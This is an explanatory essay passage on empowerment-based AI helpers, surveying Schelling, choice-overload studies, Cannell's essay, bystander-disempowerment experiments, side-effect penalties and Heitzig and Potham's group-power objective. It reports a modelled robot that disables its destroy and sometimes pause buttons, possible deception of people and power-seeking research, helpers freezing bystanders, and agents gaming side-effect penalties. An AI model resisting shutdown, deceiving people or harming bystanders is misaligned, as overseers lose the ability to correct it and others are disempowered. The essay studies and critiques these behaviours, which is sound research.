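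A helper that counts options will always book the room with the television, because a working set gives the guest 1 bit of choice, to watch or not, and without one he has 0 bits. It would also restock the house with liquor, sleeping pills and other things that Schelling notes people keep out on purpose. And it would leave the saver's £100 within reach in April, when present bias makes spending it attractive.

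The obvious alternative is to follow the earlier request. Schelling observes that people usually do this for their friends. When someone who is trying to quit smoking begs for a cigarette, or a drunk man asks for his car keys, we feel we owe more to the person they will be tomorrow, when we will have to face them.

Schelling became less sure of this as he thought about it. In a film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, although Ahab begs them to stop. At first Schelling thought that in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he noticed that he was saying so with no hot iron near him. Likewise, he only writes about getting out of bed when he is awake, so he never writes as the self that would rather stay there. He tentatively concludes that nobody can calculate whether saving the life is worth the pain, and that people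 who decide such cases are taking one self's side. A helper that counts options does this too, since it favours whichever self wants the option kept available.

American law is reluctant to enforce such requests. A weight-loss camp can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if the guest asked in advance to be held. A promise needs a second person who can insist on it, so a vow to oneself has no legal force. Schelling thinks full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, but he leaves open whether enforceable vows would do more good than harm, because people might make vows they later regret.

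The law sometimes imposes a delay, which stops people from acting on an impulse that passes quickly. A savings assistant could do the same and release the £100 a day after the request. That would block a passing whim without blocking a real change of mind, although any saver who still wanted the money the next day would get it.

### The burden of choosing

In Kreps's model, a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one, because people can ignore what they don't want. According to the *choice overload* hypothesis, a longer menu can be worse. The best-known evidence for it comes from a tasting table that Iyengar and Lepper set up in a grocery store. Among shoppers who stopped, 30 percent bought jam when the table displayed six kinds and 3 percent when it displayed 24. In another of their experiments, people who picked a chocolate from 30 kinds rated it 5.5 out of 7, while those who picked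 from six rated theirs 6.3.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had seven options on average and the large ones 34. The mean effect, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation), was virtually zero, but the results varied widely between studies. Attempts to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and the chocolate study in a laboratory found no overload.

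By contrast, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect once they accounted for moderators, the circumstances that make overload more or less likely. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If large sets made outcomes worse by 0.4 standard deviations in half of all situations and better by 0.4 in the other half, the mean effect would be zero even though set size mattered in every situation.

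The most important circumstance for a helper is whether the person already has a preference. According to Scheibehenne and colleagues, researchers who observe choice overload commonly treat the lack of a prior preference as a precondition for it. In Chernev's 2003 experiments, people with clear preferences were more likely to choose, and more satisfied, when they had more options.

This complicates goal-agnostic help. If the recipient has a settled goal that the helper doesn't know, extra options are fairly safe. The first-time boot buyer has no settled goal, so a long list is more likely to harm her, and asking what she wants also works least well with her.

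Newer evidence is mixed. In *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), more than 2,200 people donated real money to British charities, and a longer list of charities improved both the donations and the donors' experience. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a large field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in which more options could put shoppers off. A helper that offers three pairs of boots and a button for more would probably avoid most of the harm in either case, but to choose the three, it needs some idea of what the buyer wants.

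### Recipients who mean harm

A helper that ignores goals can't distinguish a resident from a burglar, so it will open the door for both. Either one gains 1 bit from the open door, but the measure leaves out the resident's loss when the burglar gets in.

In an assistance game, the helper shares the recipient's reward function, so a helper that worked out what a burglar wanted would fetch the jewellery. To refuse, it would need a standard for judging goals that doesn't come from the recipient.

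Schelling admits that people apply such standards partly for their own sake. Even if he believed that a man's true self emerged only when he was drunk enough to terrorise his family, Schelling would side with the man's inhibited self, who asks for help to stay sober. Recipients may also want limits on their own power. A commenter on the 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of someone who would like to be unable to destroy the sun with a typing error. A helper that maximised this person's control would try to give them that ability.

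### The case that empowerment is almost enough

Jacob Cannell, who wrote the essay, knows about most of these problems but still thinks that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us" and doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

His argument starts from evolution. Reproduction is the ultimate measure of an animal's success, but humans reproduce about 32 years after birth, or $10^{11}$ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, which is too far ahead for any brain to plan. People therefore evolved drives towards things that are useful for almost any goal, such as knowledge, wealth and social status. On this account, curiosity and even fun are largely forms of empowerment, and an AI that increases people's empowerment already serves much of what they value.

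Cannell adds that values change, and may change enormously over the very long futures he has in mind. An AI that learned today's values in detail could lock in a mistake, and small errors would grow as the values drifted. Health and knowledge would remain useful whatever people came to want. In symbols, he claims that as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1,

$$f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

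where $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $P$ measures the person's power, $V$ is what they really value, and $f$ turns an objective into a plan. If this is right, a far-sighted helper can plan for $P$ and never learn $V$.

Cannell also has experimental support. When Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their helper a longer horizon, it stopped blocking the recipient's way into a dead end. Cannell expects a longer horizon to fix the lander's helper too. He argues that the game is too short for the drawbacks of hovering to show. If fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot could live for years after landing, he expects that a helper that looked far enough ahead would land safely.

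This is a good argument about the early part of a plan. A young person with no settled ambitions probably benefits from health, education and some savings, and a helper could provide these without asking many questions. But the formula equates whole plans for different goals, which would mean that a would-be gardener and a would-be astronaut live the same life. That claim goes well beyond Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open.

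### What the critics replied

Charlie Steiner, in a comment on the essay, objects that such an AI would oppose his using his power for anything, because he might use it up, and would do best to persuade or rewrite him to want power for its own sake. Cannell answers that a helper of this kind has no reason to alter anyone's long-term goals, and that an AI cleverer than people would find it easier to earn the wealth itself than to brainwash them into earning it. This answers the crudest version of the objection, but the AI would still have an incentive to change any wish that involves using up power.

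The disagreement is about when people get to spend their savings. Suppose savings grow by 5 percent a year, and someone values spending next year at 90 percent of spending now. To them, £105 next year is worth £94.50 today, so they should spend their £100 now. A helper that uses 99 percent values the £105 at £103.95, so it waits. It gets the same result every year, so it never releases the money.

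Cannell accepts that long horizons favour saving. He says empowerment is a good guide only to what people want in the long term, and he would add learned human values to cover the short term, which is why his title includes "almost". He also thinks most spending is really conversion. Dinner with friends turns money into social ties, and a submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. An expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception.

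That reply works for many examples, but it requires the helper to know something about the person's values. To decide whether the dinner is a good conversion, the helper needs to know how much friendship is worth to that person in money.

In the same discussion, Stephen Zhao argues that empowerment isn't safe to maximise, and that the lander copilot's hovering shows more than a badly chosen weight. His reason is that people want to be able to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, like activists who have themselves tied to a tree. He also doubts that anyone can set the horizon properly, since too short a horizon makes the helper short-sighted and too long a horizon makes it hoard.

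A commenter, JenniferRM, asks what the helper would do if someone, after centuries of good life, decided to end it. Cannell says it would prevent this, and that any fully aligned AI should, because such a wish usually comes from suffering that the AI could relieve. Another commenter replies that several countries permit euthanasia. JenniferRM also complains more broadly that a helper that resists a person's power falling to zero will also resist smaller falls, so people would have to overpower it or bargain with it to give anything up. Cannell says they wouldn't have to, because a helper that wants to empower them would give them power over itself too.

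Another counterexample in the thread doesn't involve spending. A person faces a box that encrypts their every action and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Their empowerment is enormous because their actions determine everything, but they can't steer towards anything they want. A longer horizon doesn't solve this problem. The designer has to change the measure so that it counts only what the person could bring about on purpose. Cannell does say that a realistic measure would have to allow for the limits of what people can compute.

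### Three repairs

Designers can lengthen the horizon, count only the states that the recipient tends to seek, or switch to goal inference when the recipient is committing to something, but none of these addresses all four problems.

| Problem | Longer horizon | Counting only sought states | Switching to goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that use up options | Solved if more options follow later | Solved if the list contains a single goal | Solved if the inferred goal is right |
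| Binding a later self | Solved if the bond protects later options | Usually unsolved | Solved if the helper knows which request counts |
| Burden of choosing | Unsolved | Partly solved | Partly solved |
| Harmful goals | Unsolved | Unsolved | Solved only with a rule for refusing |
| Knowledge it brings back | When the person wants to use their options | What the person tends to do | The goal itself |

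Suppose Cannell's lander has enough fuel for ten steps. The pilot has 3 bits per step in flight, 2 bits per step on the ground, where they can walk in any of four directions, and none after a crash. With a discount factor of 0.9, hovering until the fuel runs out is worth 19.5, landing at once is worth 20, and hovering for nine steps and then landing is worth 26.1. A helper that plans this far ahead no longer lets the craft crash, but it lands when the tank is nearly empty, regardless of when the pilot wanted to land.

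A long horizon also helps with some kinds of self-binding. If a smoker who wants to quit asks the helper to hide the cigarettes, the helper has a reason to do it, because a smoker who quits may live longer and so have more options. But it has the same reason to hide them from a smoker who has thought about it and doesn't want to quit. That would be interference, and the helper can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what each smoker wants.

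Myers and colleagues hope that effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves, will favour the states people want over all others. It does exclude some options people don't use. If a couple never travel, having a child barely reduces their measured influence over their holidays, and menu items that nobody orders don't count.

Rewarding the copilot for increasing the effect of the pilot's actions doesn't make it land, since those actions have no effect on a grounded craft. A measure based on goals does better, but only if the list of goals is very short. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses such a measure, which adds up the squared chances of attaining each goal and takes the logarithm. Suppose the pilot might want either of two landing sites, and delay reduces the chance of reaching each from the air to 0.9. The pilot has $\log_2(0.81 + 0.81)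 \approx 0.70$ bits in flight and 0 after landing at one of the sites, so the copilot stays up. With one site on the list, the figures are −0.30 in flight and 0 on the ground, so the copilot lands, but only because the designer has told it the goal.

Past behaviour is also poor evidence of what someone wants when they would like to change. Schelling's traveller wants to stop watching the late film but usually watches it, so a helper that learns from his evenings will book the room with the television. A helper that learns from a habitual burglar's record will likewise conclude that he wants to get into other people's houses.

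After the deadlocks on the block grid, Du and colleagues suggested combining empowerment with goal inference, but they left the design of such hybrids to future work. The simplest hybrid adds the scores from the two methods with a fixed weight, as their copilot did. Another picks the most empowering plan among those that serve the inferred goal well enough. In both, the designer decides in advance how much to trust the inference.

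The helper could instead adjust that trust as it learns. Let $p$ be its confidence that the pilot wants to land here. It multiplies the value of landing, 1, by $p$ and the 3 bits from hovering by $1-p$, and lands only if $p > 3(1-p)$, which means $p$ above 0.75. Until then it hovers and gives the pilot time to show what they want, which seems about right. However, the threshold depends on how many points a bit is worth. If each bit counts double, the threshold rises to 0.86.

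A helper can also be confident about the wrong goal, as the kitchen helper was when it had never considered a hot-water bottle. A hybrid would have relied on its inference in that case, although keeping options open would have been safer. It is an open question whether any hybrid can cope with a badly inferred goal without fixing some arbitrary weight in advance.

Zhao considers a higher-level component that detects when someone intends to commit to a course of action, but he expects it to run into many other problems. A descending pilot may be landing or avoiding something above. The helper could ask which, and the pilot can answer more easily than the boot buyer can answer a question about tread.

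Asking works less well for people who have deliberately limited their own later choices. If a helper asks Schelling's traveller at eleven at night whether to reconnect the television, he will say yes. If the helper reconnects it, it breaks the arrangement he made that morning. If it refuses, it overrules a sober adult who knows what he is asking for, and it has to judge which of his two requests deserves more weight.

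## Bystanders and groups

Schelling's traveller makes two conflicting requests, but both are his own. A helper can also favour one person over another, who may never have agreed to have it around. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues study how helping one person, the user, affects a *bystander*, someone the helper affects but does not serve. In their example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms until nobody else in the office can arrange a meeting.

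### What a bystander loses

Yang and colleagues measure the harm by the bystander's effective empowerment, or how much the bystander's actions influence where they end up. They add this up over time, with later steps discounted, and compare the total under two helpers:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

$J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's total when the helper follows policy $\pi$. The helper learned policy $\pi_A$ for the user's benefit, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The helper disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

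Suppose the bystander has 1 bit of empowerment at every step under the reference helper. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 10 bits. The trained helper clears the user's doorway by dragging a box so that it blocks most of the bystander's doorway. This leaves the bystander with 0.4 bits per step and a discounted total of 4 bits, so $D_B$ is 10 − 4 = 6 bits.

Their theorem concerns *trade-off actions*, which increase the user's empowerment and decrease the bystander's. Let $\delta_B$ be the least that any such action takes from the bystander, and $\eta$ how many more of them the trained helper takes than the reference helper, with later ones discounted. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two helpers. The trained helper disempowers the bystander if

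$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

For example, two extra trade-off actions that take 3 bits each outweigh gains of up to 5 bits elsewhere.

This is true almost by definition, since losses larger than the gains leave a net loss. The useful part is $\eta$. A building full of narrow doorways gives a helper many chances to block people, but the harm depends on how often the helper does block them.

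### The 400 layouts

To find out how often helpers do this, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid. Each has a user, a bystander, walls, and boxes that neither of them can move. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to their own goal, and whenever one reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere.

The layouts fall into four sets of 100, which differ in what the helper can do. In each layout, the researchers trained one helper to maximise the user's empowerment and another to get the user to their goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which each helper disempowered the bystander.

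| What the helper can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about 5 percentage points or less. The two kinds of helper don't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they clearly do in the last two.

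In the layouts with the most disempowerment, a helper that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. A helper that could also pull them built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In the last set, the helper froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

The two helpers were 27 percentage points apart when neither could freeze anyone and 69 points apart when both could. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing widened the gap because a moving bystander gets in the way of a helper that pursues the user's goal, and freezing the bystander prevents this. The other helper estimates the user's empowerment by simulating three steps in which everybody else moves at random. Its estimate already accounts for bystanders who might get in the way, so this helper has less reason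 to freeze them.

The paper does not test this explanation, and its appendices complicate it. The second objective is labelled "goal inference", but this helper observes the user's goal directly, so the 96 percent comes from a helper that already knows what the user wants. The assumption of random movement is also part of how empowerment is estimated, not part of empowerment itself. A helper that maximises empowerment and has an accurate model of a bystander who always takes the same corridor might learn to freeze that bystander too.

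The reference helper acts at random, which affects all the rates. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained helper left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A random helper would sometimes move the box, so the trained helper counts as disempowering the bystander, even though it left the bystander no worse off than a helper that did nothing. In the last set, the bias could run the other way, because a random helper that can freeze people will sometimes do so. That lowers the standard the trained helper has to meet, and may partly explain why the rate for empowerment is only 27 percent.

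The layouts are also deliberately harder than average. Every user starts hemmed in by boxes, and all three agents share 25 cells. The experiment shows that a helper can harm a bystander without any incentive to do so, and that the helper's objective makes a large difference. It doesn't show how often assistants in offices or hospitals harm bystanders this way.

### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

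An obvious remedy is to train the helper to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment, $J_U + J_B$. Yang and colleagues tested this *joint empowerment* on 110 other layouts, with keys and goals in different positions, where an agent has to pick up a key before its goal counts. An ordinary empowerment-maximising helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96 percent), a far higher rate than in any of the four earlier sets. The test was therefore unusually difficult, and the results may not carry over to the 400 layouts.

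In 52 percent of the 106 layouts, joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Across all 106, it significantly raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's. Someone who pays for an assistant might object to getting less reward. The researchers reply that such a helper may be better aligned with wider social values, but they leave open whose interests should come first.

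Adding up bits also protects the bystander less than it may seem to. If an action takes the user from 1 bit to 4 and the bystander from 2 to 0, the sum rises from 3 to 4, so under this rule the helper should take the action. Changing the weights would block this trade but allow others, and there is no agreed way to choose the weights. The helper also has to know which actions every bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

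### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have worked on protecting interests that nobody mentions to the agent. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room but forgets about a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. One solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the robot changes the world more than the task requires.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty by which states the agent can still reach. Let $R(s; x)$ be how easily it can reach state $x$ from state $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1. If $s_t$ is the present state and $s'_t$ is a baseline state for comparison, *relative reachability* is

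$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. Breaking a vase makes every state where that vase is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more states.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, with the sushi still there, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent leaves the sushi alone. But under this second baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from breaking at the end of the belt can lift it off, collect the reward, and put it back to break, because the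 vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by simulating what follows from each action and comparing it with what follows from doing nothing at that one step.

*Attainable utility preservation* measures abilities instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

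$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra reward functions don't have to resemble what anybody wants. In a test where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent this.

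The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down could hide without penalty, since hiding only increases what it can do later. But improvements can also count against a helper. $\lambda$ must also be chosen carefully. In these experiments, reaching the goal ended the run and all the agent's other abilities, so the goal was worth $1 - \lambda$. An agent with $\lambda$ above 1 therefore never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

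Both penalties depend on what the agent itself can reach or achieve. Suppose a helper drags a box in front of a bystander's door. Because the helper can drag it away again later, it has lost almost nothing and incurs almost no penalty, even though the bystander is shut in. Bystander disempowerment is meant to catch this case. Yang and colleagues argue that it also catches subtler ones, in which a bystander can still get to every place but only when the helper allows it. Their definition does so in principle, but the estimate used in the experiments replaces the trained helper's future moves with random ones, so it detects a box in the doorway but not a policy of putting one there whenever the bystander approaches.

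Empowerment can miss losses that reachability detects. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent swaps the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase, which then breaks, empowerment could stay the same because one set of reachable states has replaced another of equal size. Similarly, a helper could block a bystander's way to the kitchen and open a way to an equally large broom cupboard without reducing the bystander's empowerment.

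To catch that, the helper needs some idea of what the bystander values. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes basing the penalty on other agents' future welfare and agency instead of the agent's own abilities, and *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) gives several formulas. They start from a probability $P(V)$ for each value function $V$ the bystander might have. One of them adds this term to the helper's reward:

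$$\sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state at the start and $s'$ is the state after the helper's action. Suppose the bystander wants the kitchen with probability 0.8 and the broom cupboard with probability 0.2, and reaching the right one has value 1. At the start only the kitchen is open, so the term is 0.8. If the helper's action closes the kitchen and opens the cupboard, the term falls to 0, because the formula counts the loss of the kitchen but not the gain of the cupboard. A plain average would give 0.2. The helper may also put off finishing its task to delay the penalty.

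### From one person's goals to a group's power

Heitzig and Potham combine these ideas in a single objective for a robot that affects many people. They published it in 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The objective builds up in steps from one goal of one person to the robot's choice of action.

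The robot first estimates how likely person $h$ would be to attain each goal $g$ they might have. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person has tea. The chance $C_h^g$ is 1 once the goal is attained, and before that it is

$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount for delay. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.9 and the person is certain to have tea in two steps, the chance is 0.81.

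The chances for all the goals then go into the measure of individual power introduced earlier as an alternative to channel capacity:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta}$$

The *reliability parameter* $\zeta$ must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, the value in the earlier formula. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, one giving outcome 1 or 2 and the other giving outcome 3 or 4, is worth 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always reveals which option the person took. On the floor that slides people to one of four cells at random, channel capacity is 0 bits and this measure is −2 bits.

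Group power $P$ combines the individual figures:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The *inequality parameter* $\xi$ determines how much priority the least powerful people get. If $\xi = 1$ and two people each have 3 bits of power, their group power is $-\log_2(1/8 + 1/8) = 2$.

| Individual powers | Sum | Group power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
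| 20 and 1 | 21 | 1.0 |

With $\xi = 1$, group power can never exceed the power of the weakest member. An assistant that maximizes group power would therefore reject the trade that one maximizing joint empowerment would accept. When the user goes from 1 bit to 4 and the bystander from 2 to 0, group power falls from 0.42 to −0.09.

Heitzig and Potham especially want to protect a person's last binary choice. They prove that if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, this holds for only one other person. If two others each go from 1 bit to 3, group power rises from −0.58 to −0.32 even though a third person has dropped from 1 bit to 0. Protecting that person's last choice against gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

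Favouring the weaker party isn't always what people want. Suppose a burglar has 1 bit of power and a resident has 3. If the helper lets the burglar in and each ends up with 2 bits, group power rises from 0.68 to 1. Larger groups also score worse. For example, a group of eight people with 3 bits each has a group power of 0. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics to arise in very large settings and don't try to answer them.

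The last two steps extend group power over time and turn it into behaviour:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big] \qquad \pi_r(a) \propto \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\Big)^{-\beta_r}$$

In this formula, $\eta$ controls the robot's aversion to inequality over time, as $\xi$ does for inequality between people. The robot therefore prefers steady power to a lot of power now and little later. This $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem on bystanders. The robot's discount factor is $\gamma_r$, and a larger $\rho$ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty.

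The robot doesn't always take the best action. If one action is one bit better than another on $L$, and $\beta_r$ is 5, the robot is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely to take it. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure probably leaves out some aspects of power, and an agent that fully maximised it might sacrifice those.

So far the only experiment is a small one from 2025, with one robot and one person on a grid with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging for the individual part of the objective, but the experiment couldn't test the group part because it included only one person.

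### Predicted behaviour

The remaining predictions come from small models that Heitzig and Potham solve analytically, and from some informal reasoning. In several of them, the robot behaves like a considerate assistant. For example, if a Boltzmann-rational person with rationality $\beta_h$ must pick from a menu where each item serves a different goal, the robot will offer about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ items, or about six when $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$. A longer menu would cover more goals but make each one harder to find.

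The robot also asks for confirmation before it takes an irreversible action. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. The person's chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks only once, because delays and mistaken answers begin to outweigh the benefit of asking again.

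The robot also has a reason to make binding promises, since people can plan better if they know how it will respond. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not its realism.

The robot may prevent people from switching it off. In the model, it has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working, because a pause interrupts its help only temporarily, but it disables the destroy button because people would lose its help permanently. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, it disables the pause button too. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, so the robot allows pausing only if it expects the person to press the button in fewer than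 about one step in eleven.

In the off-switch game, a helper accepts correction because the person knows something it doesn't. Heitzig and Potham's robot, however, has more reason to resist correction the more useful it thinks it is, and that is the belief people would most want to correct if it were wrong. This seems to me a serious weakness in an objective designed for safety, although they report it openly.

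They expect other side effects too. The robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate, for example by telling each of two neighbours that the other is saving water. It might also do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it was trying to empower. They suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down at any time, so that people don't become dependent on it.

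### Does the robot need to know what people want?

Heitzig and Potham describe the approach as goal-agnostic because the robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about anybody's actual goals. That is true of any one person at any one time, but the robot still needs a model of how people act on their goals, because it can't calculate $C_h^g$ without predicting what the person would do if they had goal $g$.

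Such a model is as hard to infer from behaviour as the goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person who always takes tea, and who could be a competent tea lover or a coffee lover who always picks the wrong drink. Under the first model, the person would take coffee if they wanted it, so they can attain either goal and have 1 bit of power. Under the second, they would get the wrong drink whichever one they wanted. The person's choices fit both models, but the robot should leave the competent tea lover alone and help the mistaken coffee lover.

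Errors in the robot's model can also stop it from helping when it should. Suppose it believes that a person can open either of two doors, each leading to a different goal, and so calculates the person's power as 1 bit. If the doors are so heavy that attempts to open them succeed only half the time, the person's real power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit. The robot doesn't help because it overestimates the person's power. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking", where training produces a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world.

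The robot also gives equal weight to every possible goal on its list. Suppose it can unlock only one of two cupboards, one with tea and the other with coffee and a hot-water bottle. If the list has one entry for each item, the first cupboard gives 0 bits and the second gives 1, so the robot unlocks the second. If somebody splits the "tea" entry into eight varieties, the first cupboard gives 3 bits and the robot unlocks that one instead, although nobody's wishes have changed.

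Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and suggest treating every possible state as a goal. The designer would then not have to write a list, but would still decide how finely to describe the states, and a description that distinguishes eight teas has the same effect. For the ordinary version, they hope to extract typical human goals from language models, which have learned them from what people write. The robot therefore doesn't need information about the individual, but it relies heavily on information about people in general, so someone with unusual goals or unusual ways of pursuing them could lose out.

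The robot can also take a middle way, starting with all goals equally weighted and adjusting the weights as it learns about the person. The faster it learns, the more it behaves like the helper in an assistance game.

### Assistance games with several people

In an assistance game with several people, the helper tries to learn what each of them wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves $N$ people, whose payoffs may differ widely, and tries to maximise the sum of those payoffs. Unlike a sole recipient, someone who shares a robot has a motive to mislead it to get a larger share of its help. Impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to these games, so the robot can't assume that people will show it their true preferences.

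One safeguard is to ensure that people lose something by misleading the robot. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, people first act for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for everyone. Suppose two housemates cook their own dinners before a robot takes over the shared kitchen. One of them could influence the robot's menu by cooking her second-favourite dish instead of her favourite. She would lose 0.1 per dinner and gain 0.5 in total from the changed menu. Misleading the robot is therefore worthwhile if she cooks three dinners and loses 0.3, but not if she cooks ten and loses 1.

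In a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind. If people earn a large enough fraction of the total reward through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences straightforwardly. This condition is hard to meet with a very capable robot, which would probably produce most of the reward itself.

Heitzig and Potham's robot gives nobody a reason to lie about their goals, since it doesn't use them. But it favours people with little power, so if it judges people's abilities from what they do, they could gain by acting helpless.

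The two approaches also treat losses differently. A robot that maximises the sum of payoffs will take something from one person whenever the others gain more than that person loses, and the sum means little unless everybody's payoffs are on the same scale. Heitzig and Potham avoid the scale problem by using chances of attaining goals, which always lie between 0 and 1. Bystanders are even worse off in an assistance game, because the robot isn't required to learn their preferences or add them to the sum.

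Heitzig and Potham mention one way to combine the approaches. The robot could serve a single person through an ordinary assistance game but choose only actions that don't reduce humanity's power in the long run. The manager's scheduling assistant could learn which rooms the manager likes, but would have to stop booking them once doing so left the rest of the office with too little choice. Nobody has tested this, and there may be situations in which no action meets the condition.
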